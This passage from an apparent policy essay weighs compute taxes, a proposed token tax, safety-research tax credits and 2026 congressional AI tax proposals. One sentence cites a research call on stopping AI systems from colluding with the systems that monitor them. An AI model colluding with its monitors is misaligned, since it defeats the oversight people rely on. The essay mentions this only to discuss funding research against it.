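A tax in one country can also lead developers to train their models abroad. A partial remedy would be to copy the November export rule, which counts computing by where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Under such a tax, an American developer would owe as much for a training run in Malaysia as for one in Virginia. The developer could avoid the tax only by moving its headquarters or hiding the run from the tax authority.

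On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he gave no details of how the tax would work and had not yet discussed it with his officials. IBTimes UK adds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump didn't say what authority he would use. Developers could also avoid a tax on building by renting computing from foreign owners.

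### Would a token tax be easier?

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the tokens that a model processes for its users. The developer would pay each country's government a percentage of what it billed customers there for tokens. Only companies above a certain revenue would owe the tax, and only on sales to final consumers, so a chatbot sold to another business would be exempt.

The token tax is meant to replace the wage taxes that governments could lose if AI takes over people's work, and to give countries without AI developers a share of the revenue. For these purposes it has an advantage over a compute tax, because moving a data centre doesn't change where the customer lives.

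For safety, a token tax is a poor substitute. A developer would pay nothing while it trained a dangerous model and tested it internally, and the tax would be the same for careful and careless companies. It would also discourage the use of existing models, which market power already keeps too low. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax has the advantage of interfering less with innovation than a tax on FLOPs, the individual calculations that chips perform. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would see this as a disadvantage.

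They also argue that a token tax is more stable than a FLOP tax. If a model needs half as many FLOPs to produce the same 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax falls by half and a token tax stays the same. This holds only for a fixed charge per token. They propose a percentage of the bill, which falls with the price. A 10 per cent tax would have dropped from $1 per million input tokens for OpenAI's o3 to 12.5 cents for GPT-5.

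A percentage is easier to collect, because tax authorities already know how to check invoices. A fixed charge per token would hold its value, but then somebody would have to verify the number of tokens. Developers can split the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly answer with a cheaper model, or run up hidden tokens while the model reasons. Irwin and colleagues suggest three stages of checking:

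1. The cloud company compares the developer's token count with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil.
3. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so only the third would work at present. The first also requires the cloud company to be independent of the developer, but Google is both. Customers who download a model and run it on their own chips would avoid all three stages. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these customers through an international register of advanced chips, which would be just as useful for a tax on training.

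Other countries would also have to consider how the United States might react. It threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the sales of its digital companies, and a token tax would fall largely on American developers.

### What counts as safety research?

A subsidy, like a tax, needs a definition of what it covers. The American research tax credit already requires tax inspectors to decide which spending on salaries and rented computing counts as research. A safety credit would require a finer distinction, because the same engineers may do safety and capability research on the same machines.

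The Alignment Project's research agenda shows how broad safety research is. One part, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, is a call for research on how to stop AI systems from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and on when a model will reveal information it has. The first topic is plainly safety research, but the second could also help a developer build a more reliable product, which it would have wanted anyway. Experts who award grants can compare such projects before paying for them, whereas a tax inspector sees only the costs afterwards.

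China's experience shows how much relabelling to expect when tax breaks depend on research spending. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studied a programme that cut a company's profit tax from 25 to 15 per cent if its research spending reached a threshold of 3 to 6 per cent of sales, depending on the company's size. Companies just above the threshold reported unusually low administrative costs, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

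If a quarter of claims for a safety credit were false in the same way, the credit would still pay mostly for real research, but at a higher price. Suppose a developer claims a 25 per cent credit on $200 million, of which $48 million is relabelled capability work. The government pays $50 million for $152 million of safety research, or 33 cents per dollar instead of 25. Crowding out would further raise the cost of each additional dollar of safety research.

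Relabelling could easily be a bigger problem for an AI safety subsidy than it was in China. An office rent bill is easy to distinguish from a laboratory's costs, but an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may honestly believe that she is working on both safety and capability. An expert body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could approve projects in advance and leave the tax authority to check the spending. The center would need far more than $10 million a year to do that for every frontier developer.

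A smaller incentive would encourage less cheating but also achieve less. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, sketches an extra tax deduction equal to 50 per cent of safety spending. At the American tax rate of 21 per cent, this would save a developer 10.5 cents on each dollar spent. The post expresses doubt that the idea is promising, given the problems of designing it.

### What has Congress proposed?

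The main American proposals in 2026 would share the gains from AI or pay for data centres' effects on their neighbours. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that technology companies would pay into for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. None of the three would tax training compute. The 25 per cent credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested and the package from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel came from outside government.

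The US Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a tax he opposed. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed, including any tax on AI companies, will lapse when it ends, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
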